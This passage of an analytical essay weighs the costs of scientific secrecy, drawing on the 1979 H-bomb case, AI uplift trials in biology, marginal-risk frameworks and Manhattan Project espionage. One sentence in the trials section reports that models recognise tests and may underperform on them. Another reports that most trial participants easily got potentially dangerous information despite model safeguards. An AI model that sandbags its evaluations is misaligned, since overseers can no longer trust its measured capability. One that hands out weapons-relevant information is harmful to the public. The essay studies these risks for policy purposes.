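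Neither had to settle the matter, because a computer programmer named Charles Hansen described the bomb in a letter to a senator. By mid-September, copies had reached several newspapers. The government obtained an order against one of them, but on Sunday 16 September another, in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter. The next day the Justice Department moved to drop its suits. The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979) quotes the department's spokesman as saying that the letter exposed the three "critical concepts" the government had been trying to protect. Administration sources said Hansen's account was more accurate than Morland's.

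Hansen's letter is good evidence of independent discovery if he worked from public sources. But the government suspected that scientists had leaked material, according to a press report headed *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*. If people who knew the answer helped him, the letter mostly shows how hard it is to keep a secret during a public fight about it.

Either way, the injunction achieved very little. It delayed one article by about six months. Bethe worried most about South Africa and Argentina, but by his own account neither yet had even a fission bomb, so six months would hardly have affected when either got a hydrogen bomb. Warren was right that time can matter in weapons development, and he could not have foreseen Hansen's letter, but the delay was short compared with the years such a programme takes.

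By suing, the government also signaled which article to take seriously. Kidder complained that its sworn statements had confirmed Morland's work and advertised that someone with only an undergraduate degree in economics had found the secret. The spokesman's remarks in September then gave Hansen credibility in the same way. Government lawyers said that some of their secret filings were more sensitive than Morland's article. Bethe accepted that the publicity gave other countries a reason to look into hydrogen bombs, but he asked what the government was supposed to do, since a policy of never objecting would let anyone publish any major military secret.

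### "Someone else will publish it"

Bethe's question also arises for scientists who discover something dangerous. A researcher with a hazardous result may reason that three other groups are close to it and that one will publish within six months. Withholding the paper then seems pointless, because it would give the world at most six months of extra safety and the researcher would lose the credit.

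Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should disregard whether others would publish the result anyway. They should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than what one paper changes. Suppose four groups have the same result and would all prefer that nobody published it, but each publishes because it expects the others to. Each group is right about what the others will do, but the result becomes public only because all four reason this way. If they all follow the rule they would like everyone to follow, the result stays secret.

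Shevlane and Dafoe say the same about the excuse that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print. The Nth Country Experiment supports them. Probably no single paper the three physicists read showed how to design a bomb, but twenty years of such papers let them design one, even though they were beginners. Shevlane and Dafoe's reply is less convincing for results that are already published, because no rule can withdraw a paper that people have read.

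The case for restriction is also weaker when some of the people who could publish won't comply. Leo Szilard's 1939 appeal to fission physicists failed partly because Frédéric Joliot's group in France refused to go along. Once that group had published a result, American physicists could not keep it secret by withholding their own. The graphite measurement of 1940 did stay secret, because the people who had it cooperated and the Germans got their own measurement wrong.

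Most fields lie between these cases. Kidder's bundle included a 1977 letter from Livermore's classification officer, Arthur Thomas, about fusion researchers in Germany who had worked out an idea that the United States still classified. Thomas thought they were keeping to a tacit "gentlemen's agreement" not to publish their speculations, but would publish once they had results. American silence could therefore delay publication but not prevent it. Thomas doubted it was wise to wait until others were discussing the idea before admitting to knowing about it.

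Shevlane and Dafoe do count independent discovery by attackers, presumably because no scientific norm will stop attackers from working out the result themselves. A rival who will publish whatever anyone else does belongs in the same category. The researcher can still ask what rule everyone open to persuasion should follow, but has to take the rival's publication as given. Withholding the result delays its release by up to two years if the rival is two years behind, but hardly at all if the rival's paper is already being printed. Even then, the researcher may be able to leave out details that the rival does not have. It is hard to judge which rivals cannot be persuaded, because each of the four groups also said that the others would publish anyway.

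An early example in AI is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news, so it held back the larger versions' weights, the trained parameters that make a model work, and planned to release them in stages. By October two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had replicated a version of the model and published it. They wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile. Other groups did not follow OpenAI's approach. Salesforce, for example, published its own language model in full straight away, and its chief scientist argued that defenders needed access to such tools.

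The students showed that people with their skills and computing resources could rebuild the model, but not that those people would have invented it. As Shevlane and Dafoe note, many actors can recreate a model from a research paper, while very few outside the field could have had the original insight. The students also didn't show that a typical producer of fake reviews could have rebuilt the model, but that stopped mattering once they published their version. They had set out to prove that the knowledge was available to capable misusers, and publishing let anyone download the model, including less capable misusers. The case also provides little evidence about models that cost far more to train than two students could afford.

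### Conditions for restricting research

In 1982 a panel of the American national academies, under the physicist Dale Corson, proposed a rule that takes account of people who will not cooperate. Officials at the time feared that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from American science and wanted tighter controls on universities. The panel agreed that a great deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but found that very little of it came from universities or open scientific communication. In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), it recommended no restriction of any kind on university research unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

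- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves techniques of production.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly nations that could also be a source have equally secure controls.

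The fourth condition tests whether the information would be available anyway. If a laboratory in a friendly country could supply the same information and has looser controls, American universities should publish rather than hold back in the hope that others follow their example. The test would have ruled out restricting the fission results that Joliot's group was about to publish. Restriction becomes more worthwhile when allies agree to similar controls, so a government that wants to protect a technology has to negotiate with them first.

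The first and third conditions concern delay. Knowledge that takes twenty years to become a weapon will probably have spread by then, so withholding it for a few years achieves little. Research that leads to a product within months is a better candidate for restriction. Even when all four conditions held, the panel wanted only mild measures for work that did not need classification. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from projects it funded and have 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish.

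A 1985 directive from President Reagan cited the Corson panel and seemed to affirm that fundamental research should remain as unrestricted as possible. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), Harold Relyea judged in a book on security controls over science that the directive reflected the panel's work only imperfectly. The panel said that it had concentrated on the Soviet Union. Its fourth condition is easier to apply to one rival government than to many scattered possible misusers, any of whom might learn the information elsewhere.

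### How long secrets last

If information becomes easier to get over time, anyone keeping it secret needs to estimate how long the secret will last. The Pentagon put that question to a task force of its scientific advisory body, the Defense Science Board (1970). The physicist Frederick Seitz led the group, which included Edward Teller, a principal designer of the hydrogen bomb. They guessed that tightly controlled information would remain secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised the Pentagon not to rely on keeping vital information secret for more than a year. In their summary, however, they called even five years unlikely for classified information in general.

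The shorter period for vital information makes sense, because rivals try hardest to get what matters most. The task force expected them to succeed through spying, independent discovery or other means, and noted that neither Britain nor China had taken long to develop hydrogen weapons despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. It also thought that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret, such as the fact that an atomic bomb can work, and that detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques were more worth protecting. It proposed making most classified documents public automatically after one to five years, and said officials could usefully cut the volume of classified technical information by as much as 90%.

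These figures are the judgement of experienced people, and the task force gave no data or method for them. It was estimating how long a secret would last against a potential enemy, which in 1970 chiefly meant the Soviet Union. How long a secret lasts depends heavily on who is trying to learn it, as the hydrogen bomb shows. Teller's generation could not keep it from the Soviet Union for long, yet when Warren ruled in 1979, about 26 years after the first American test, only five countries had one. Secrecy was not the only reason, since most countries also lacked the industry or the desire to build one. But Kidder himself dated the end of the secret to 1976, so by his account the central idea had stayed out of the open literature for more than twenty years.

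The task force said that secrecy works far better against "restrained friends" and incompetents than against a determined adversary, and that neither of the first two groups poses a serious threat. That view was sensible when the worry was another superpower. If the worry is a small group with little training, the restriction has to stop the people the task force dismissed as incompetent, and it may keep working against them long after a rival government has learned the secret.

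## How much the information adds to an actor's ability to do harm

Suppose the dam firm's report on its floodgates leaks. How much it helps an attacker depends partly on the chance *u* that the attacker could carry out the attack with the report in hand. It also depends on *a*, the counterfactual availability of what the report reveals. Without the leak the attack succeeds with probability *u* × *a*, and with the leak it succeeds with probability *u*. The misuse uplift is the difference, *u* × (1 − *a*). Some invented figures show how it varies:

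| Attacker | Could use the report (*u*) | Would learn of the flaw anyway (*a*) | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vandal with no training | 1% | 0% | 1 point |
| Disgruntled control engineer | 40% | 25% | 30 points |
| Foreign intelligence service | 90% | 95% | 4.5 points |

Hazardous information adds most to the abilities of people who can apply it but could not discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability the "Goldilocks zone". A vandal falls below it, with too little skill to make much use of the information. An intelligence service gains little because it could probably discover the information on its own.

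The number of people at each skill level also matters. If a hundred vandals and one engineer want to flood the valley, the leak adds one expected attack from the vandals and 0.3 from the engineer. A small uplift for many people with little skill can therefore do more harm than a large uplift for a few people with more.

### Insights, recipes and tools

Which actors gain most depends on the kind of information. Even very capable attackers gain from an insight that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had. A recipe, such as the computer code behind a research paper, mostly helps less capable people, because experts could reconstruct it from the paper. A ready-made tool helps even people with very little expertise. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of exploit code, which lets such people take advantage of a software flaw.

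The weights of an AI model are a tool of this kind, and they most help attackers who can run the model but can't afford to train it. For example, a fraudster who couldn't rebuild GPT-2 would have needed a ready-made copy.

A scientist can therefore publish an insight but withhold the tool, which denies help to the least capable actors. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that this protection may not last, because a published insight often prompts other people to make it easy to use. AI coding agents could speed this up. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the biosecurity group SecureBio have built a test of whether such agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited public information, as AISI explains in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). AISI expects the agents to get better at this. If they do, publishing a paper but withholding its tool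 would give less protection.

### Tacit knowledge

Even a complete recipe leaves out what its writer knows from practice. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case that this tacit knowledge matters in a 1995 article on nuclear weapons in the *American Journal of Sociology*. The weapon designers they interviewed said they relied on judgement that had taken years to acquire. The designers' computer programs simplified the physics, so they had to decide how far to trust a prediction. They learned to do this from older colleagues and from test explosions.

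MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that had the explicit knowledge early. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Even so, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, and Britain did not test one until 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers retired without training successors, the world might partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

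The dates are weaker evidence than the interviews, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. The Nth Country Experiment is evidence that tacit knowledge matters less, though its physicists did not have to build their design. Tacit knowledge probably matters more for making and refining a weapon than for producing a first design on paper.

In biology the usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack. In the early 1990s it also tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and released what it had made several times with no known deaths. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2011 study from the Center for a New American Security. The biological programme failed even though the cult was wealthy and had a biologist with graduate training. Genetic tests later showed that the anthrax it sprayed from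 a Tokyo building in 1993 belonged to a strain used in animal vaccines. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), compared Aum with several state programmes and attributed much of the difference to organization. Teams succeed when people stay together and share what they learn, both of which are difficult for a group hiding from the police.

Aum's failure is good evidence that money and a degree are not enough, but it doesn't show that the group failed for lack of manual skill. Aum used a harmless strain, a mistake that a knowledgeable colleague could have pointed out in conversation. SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw a similar distinction in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They separate "weak" tacit knowledge, which experts could write down but usually haven't, from "somatic" knowledge, such as muscle memory, and "communal" knowledge,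 which is spread across the members of a group.

An AI assistant can't practise a technique on someone's behalf. But it may have absorbed much of the weak kind of tacit knowledge from technical writing, and it can answer follow-up questions at any hour, as a colleague would. If so, a lack of tacit knowledge is less of a barrier to using dangerous recipes than it used to be.

Jia and colleagues also think that people overrate hands-on skill as a barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose a failure no manual covers takes years. American universities alone awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Their argument holds only if the simplest route to misuse needs just basic laboratory skills, and it is hard to examine that premise in public without describing the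 route. Aum's failure is some evidence against the premise, but a single case from thirty years ago can't settle it.

### Trials of AI assistance

Researchers can test how much a chatbot adds to someone's ability to do harm by giving some people the chatbot and others only the internet, then comparing how they do on the same task. Developers and governments call these tests *uplift trials*.

The first trials, which used models that are now long out of date, found little effect. In 2024 the research organization RAND had small teams plan biological attacks, with or without a language model. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates the trials to date, the comparison covered 15 teams and had a p-value of 0.64. If the model made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 64%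 of the time. The same year OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. The model raised the experts' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant.

By 2025 Anthropic was finding larger effects. In its trials, people using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the comparison group, and people using the smaller Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. The result was part of why Anthropic put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

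Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study, in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems for up to 13 hours at a time. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it throughout. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. This may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information from the models despite their safeguards.

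*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports quite different results from the largest laboratory trial. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they spent 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and how to use a chatbot, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

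Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, they pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

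Low completion rates made the trial less informative than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is decent evidence against a huge effect of mid-2025 models on beginners, but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

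The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent and much smaller trial. Reflection, a company that publishes its models' weights, ran it on its own model, Beam, before release. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a pandemic virus, which scientists had already done. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the Kimi users. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That seems fair for the typical participant, but no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the person who scored 56 would have done as well with a search engine.

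### Why the results differ

The gap between the results of the two large 2026 studies has more to do with the tasks than with the models. Both studies gave participants the leading systems of mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Zhang and colleagues asked for answers to questions and computer-based designs, which language models can produce directly, while Hong and colleagues asked people to keep cells alive and handle equipment. Both groups in the Hong study rated YouTube the most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows what a healthy culture or steady handling looks like.

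Beginners also make poor use of good advice. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can tell when an answer is wrong and what to ask next, while a beginner can't. An AI assistant may therefore help people with intermediate expertise the most. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and a chemist who has never worked with viruses might gain more than a philosophy graduate or a virologist. Most of the recent trials recruited people with little expertise, for whom the formula above would predict a small uplift.

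Some of the failures in the laboratory were due to the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial for one task, in which participants had to choose the right materials from a list before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41% (12 out of 29) instead of 21% (12 out of 56). The lower rate had made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

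The 29 may have been more careful or more able than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for an average beginner. Still, a better model can solve the problem of picking items from a list. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Until somebody repeats the laboratory trial with current models, the 2025 result is a poor guide to how much those models can help a beginner.

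Test scores are not a good substitute for a new trial. On a set of questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models that Reflection tested beat the reference score for human experts, and Beam scored nearly twice that reference. Yet nine of the ten novices who used Beam produced a worthless plan. Scores may also understate what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that models increasingly recognize tests and may underperform in them, so a newer model that scores lower than its predecessor is not necessarily less capable.

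### The marginal risk framework

Both kinds of trial ask what a model adds to what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method for judging open-weight models around that question. They define *marginal risk* as the extent to which such models increase the harm from intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework has six parts:

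1. **Threat identification.** Say who might misuse the model, and how.
2. **Existing risk.** Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Describe what already stops or limits it.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show how much open models add, given those defences.
5. **Ease of defending against new risks.** Ask whether defences can grow to meet the addition, and at what cost.
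6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the analysis takes for granted, so that others can challenge it.

An uplift trial provides evidence mainly about the fourth part. In the dam example, a trial might show that the leaked report doubles an engineer's chance of opening the gates. Whether that matters depends on how many engineers want to open the gates, whether guards would stop them, and how soon the firm can repair the flaw.

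Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to explain why people disagreed so much about open models. They surveyed studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most did not clearly assess marginal risk. Because the studies covered different parts of the framework, one could warn of a threat and another dismiss it without contradiction. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools.

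Assessments of marginal risk can go out of date quickly. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that the marginal risk from models that find software flaws was low. Two years later Anthropic limited access to a model because it was so good at finding them. Kapoor and colleagues had said the risk would change as models and defences improved, so this doesn't refute their method, but it shows how often someone would have to repeat the assessment.

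Studies also need to report results in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. An AI assistant that makes a novice 2.5 times as likely to succeed adds 1.5 percentage points if the starting chance is 1%, but almost nothing if it is one in a million.

### The rising baseline

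The main objection to marginal risk is that each release can raise the baseline against which the next is judged. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1%, and developers may release any model that raises the chance by no more than a tenth of the level set by existing models. Each increase looks minor, but after twenty releases at this limit the yearly chance is 1% × 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth. A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can stay under any limit by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding a little risk in the same month together add ten times as much.

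Comparing a model with its rivals can hide a large risk even if no developer raises the risk in small steps. In an example adapted from the comments under *marginal risk is bs*, three open-weight models each give an attacker an independent 80% chance of success. With all three available, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With any two, it is still 96%. Each developer can truthfully report that its own model adds only about three percentage points, although the attacker would have had no chance if none of them had released its model.

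Companies reason this way, at least in their published frameworks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some frameworks let the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI says it would announce such a change and stay more protective than the rival. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under its framework means no material expansion of the threat relative to comparable open-weight models.

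The comparison is also hard to make. Williams and colleagues point out that a company may overestimate a rival's model or miss safeguards it can't see from outside, and then weaken its own safeguards unnecessarily. Small trials add to the difficulty. Hong and colleagues' trial had 153 participants and would have missed a doubling of the odds almost two times out of three. If a model counts as safe when it shows no significant difference from the last one, several models in a row could each double the odds and still pass.

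There are still good reasons to compare a model with what already exists. If a developer withholds a model that is no more useful to attackers than one anybody can download, it prevents little misuse and loses whatever outside researchers would have found by inspecting the weights. Beam's users scored lower than Kimi K3's, and a model that adds nothing doesn't raise the baseline for later releases. The objection applies when releases keep adding something, or when developers who could have agreed to hold back each justify releasing by pointing to the others. Shevlane and Dafoe address the latter case when they advise choosing the rule one would want the whole field to follow.

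Several proposals aim to keep the comparison while preventing small increases in risk from adding up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends first setting a stable level of tolerable risk, then checking each increment against it. In the example above, a 2% ceiling would have stopped the releases after the seventh, when the yearly chance was about 1.9%. The report also recommends stronger defences across society, which could keep the added risk low as the models improve.

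Another reply is to measure from a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk in a world without language models and measures every increase from there. Developers' policies are inconsistent about the baseline, so *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers at least to say whether they are comparing a model with the technology of 2023 or with the most dangerous models already available.

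A fixed starting point shows how much danger has built up, but it overstates what one developer can prevent, because it attributes to a new model all the help that people can already get from older ones. Developers could report both the increase since 2023 and the increase over current models. Governments could use the first to judge whether the total danger had become intolerable, and a developer could use the second to judge what its own restraint could achieve. If the total is too high and the developer's share is small, the remedy is an agreement among developers or better defences, since one company acting alone would change little.

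### What a trial cannot measure

Setting a ceiling on total risk requires an estimate of that risk, and trials are a weak basis for one. Their participants are volunteers, and the people most able to do harm are rare. If one person in a thousand had the talent and persistence to turn an AI assistant's help into a working weapon, a group of 77, the size of Hong and colleagues' AI group, would have about a 7% chance of including at least one. Averages also hide the few who do well. Both of Reflection's groups had a median score of zero, and the only potentially worrying result came from a single participant.

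Trials are also short. Each participant in the laboratory trial had at most 156 hours and could not study at home, whereas Aum's members worked on biological weapons for several years. Someone with that much time can repeat failed steps, take a course, recruit a specialist and switch to a better model when one comes out. Researchers also can't recruit people who want to kill, or let participants make a complete weapon, because no ethics board would approve it.

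Some of the omissions could make the danger look larger than it is. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. A real group would have to find a site, buy equipment without attracting attention and join all the steps together. A trial that found a large uplift on individual tasks could therefore overstate how many people could complete an attack.

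James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that researchers should at least specify the attacker before they run a test. The proposed profile covers technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. It would show that a five-hour trial of people without scientific training represents one kind of attacker but not a patient, well-funded group. Even if the participants matched the attacker better, a negative result would prove less than a positive one. In February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic said that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

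## Whom secrecy keeps out: state adversaries and independent reviewers

A state can get round a restriction in ways that most other misusers cannot. It can pay an employee for documents, break into a computer network, or set its own scientists to work on the same problem for years. An outside expert who wants to check the work for faults will usually do none of these things, because they are illegal or far too expensive. The asymmetry argument against secrecy starts from that difference:

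1. A determined state can learn a restricted secret anyway, by spying on the holders, stealing it or rediscovering it.
2. Independent reviewers obey the rules, so they see only what the holders give them.
3. A restriction aimed at a state may therefore remove more scrutiny than it removes capability from the state.

In the dam example, the foreign intelligence service had a 95% chance of learning of the flaw without the firm's report. Secrecy therefore lowers the service's chance of learning of it by at most five percentage points, but it removes nearly all of the hydrologist's chance of reading about the repair. These figures measure access, though, and secrecy should be judged by its effect on harm. The five-point reduction could easily matter more than the lost review if the service intends to flood a city and the hydrologist would have found only a trivial error. So the argument also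 requires reviewers who would catch serious faults that insiders miss.

The Manhattan Project is a good case for testing whom secrecy keeps out, because historians now know much about what spies, politicians and plant workers each learned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has used the project as an analogy for secret AI development.

### What the Soviet Union learned

In the summer of 1941 a committee of British physicists, known as MAUD, reported that a uranium bomb was feasible within a few years. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that the report reached Moscow that October through John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). President Roosevelt's science adviser briefed him on it that same month.

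Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team, moved to Los Alamos in 1944. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarizes Holloway's book, Fuchs gave the Soviets a description of the plutonium bomb that included the key information on how to detonate it and a sketch showing its components and important dimensions. He also reported the planned date of the first test. Through him, Soviet leaders also knew how few bombs the United States had after the war: nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947.

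Theodore Hall, a physicist who arrived at Los Alamos as a teenager, also passed on information about the bomb. He and Fuchs did not know about each other. *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account on MiGFlug, stresses that Hall's reports independently confirmed Fuchs's, which mattered to an intelligence service that trusted nobody.

Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, distrusted his own agents so much that he suspected the Americans of planting the reports to make the Soviet Union waste money. Nobody in Moscow acted on the MAUD report for months, though the German army's advance on the city was enough to explain the delay. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 and turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, could not tell his colleagues that he was reading stolen papers, so he suggested promising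 lines of research at seminars and the physicists did the work themselves.

The first premise therefore holds for the Soviet Union, although Soviet leaders had good evidence that a bomb was possible nearly four years before Hiroshima and made little use of it. A state that has stolen a secret still has to believe it, pay for the work and get the information to people who can use it.

### How much time the spies saved

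The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the best estimates are that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American bomb. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, said in an interview in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) that the intelligence saved one or two years at most. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate that Fuchs's spying alone saved six months to two years. A CIA review of a biography of Fuchs makes a stronger claim, that the 1949 test was the direct result of Soviet infiltration.

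Some of these witnesses had a stake in the answer. When former Soviet intelligence officers claimed the credit in the 1990s, the scientists were furious and published secret records to show how much they had done themselves. But American forecasters of the 1940s, who did not know about Fuchs, reached similar estimates. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes an estimate of five years from 1946, and the CIA guessed in 1946 that it would be between 1950 and 1953. A saving of one to three years seems about right.

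That figure is easy to misuse because it compares the secrecy the United States actually had, spies included, with secrecy that never leaked. Someone deciding whether to restrict information needs to compare leaky secrecy with publication. In this case, that means estimating how much sooner than 1949 the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb if the Americans had published the whole design in 1945.

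More design information would probably not have given the Soviet Union a bomb much sooner, because Kurchatov already had most of the design and was short of uranium. Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get the ore. It found large deposits in its zone of Germany in 1946, and by 1951 about 200,000 people were mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Soviet scientists searching Germany in 1945 had also found a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The lower estimates of the time saved by all of Fuchs's spying are also about a year.

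The Americans also tried to control ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's supply and claimed in December 1945 to control about 90% of it. He underestimated how much remained to be found. Still, restricting ore has an advantage over restricting information, because it doesn't prevent reviewers from checking claims.

Delaying a rival may still be worthwhile. History Today's article calls six months to two years insignificant beside decades of nuclear confrontation, but if the Soviet Union had first tested a bomb in 1951 or 1952, the United States would have been the only nuclear power when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Nobody can say whether Stalin would then have refused to approve the invasion. A government might reasonably sacrifice a lot for the chance that he would, but it would have needed much better secrecy than Groves achieved.

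### What Congress learned

While Moscow was receiving reports from Los Alamos, almost no one in Congress knew the laboratory existed. Kenneth Nichols, the engineer officer who oversaw the project's plants, said in a 1965 interview (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview*) that until 1945, three members of the House and three senators knew, out of 531 members of Congress. The War Department put the project's money into its ordinary budget under bland headings such as "Expediting Production".

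Harry Truman, then a senator leading an inquiry into wasteful war spending, began looking into the project, but Roosevelt asked him to stop. Truman learned the details only when he became president in April 1945. That spring, Representative Albert Engel and others questioned the spending, just as the project was asking for another $600 million or $800 million. As a compromise, members of the appropriations subcommittee visited Oak Ridge, the project's uranium complex in Tennessee, and held a secret hearing there.

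It is hard to show that this did any harm. Nichols mentions one fault that auditors would have spotted quickly. He and Groves signed contracts for nearly two years without finding out what legal authority they had. They settled the question in April 1944, with a delegation of powers backdated to September 1942, because the chemical company DuPont wanted copies of the authority for its files. The lapse seems to have had no ill effects. Nichols thought that keeping so large a project secret from the country in peacetime would be impossible and should not be permitted.

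Most members of Congress could not have checked the physics in any case. They might have asked whether the money was well spent or whether the country wanted such a weapon, but they would not have noticed that a tank of liquid was dangerous.

### The danger at Oak Ridge

Workers at Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, which can sustain a nuclear explosion, from the much more common uranium-238. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman recalled that the senior staff knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the people under them did not know what they were making. The plant also kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on going to see why. The Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place, but eventually let him go.

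As he walked through the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they meant to handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said they did. When he asked whether it might explode, he found that they had not considered the question.

The Army had considered the danger. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required, and that the plant would never hold that much purified material. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones, so a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water. Feynman says the plant would have blown up. An accident would more likely have produced a burst of radiation than a bomb-sized explosion, but the radiation could have killed people nearby.

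Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had two groups calculate how much uranium the Oak Ridge plant could safely keep together, and Feynman took the results there. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium piled up in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff rules to follow without explaining them. Feynman said that they could not obey rules they did not understand. As Oppenheimer had instructed, he added that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the rules were explained. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed to let him explain them.

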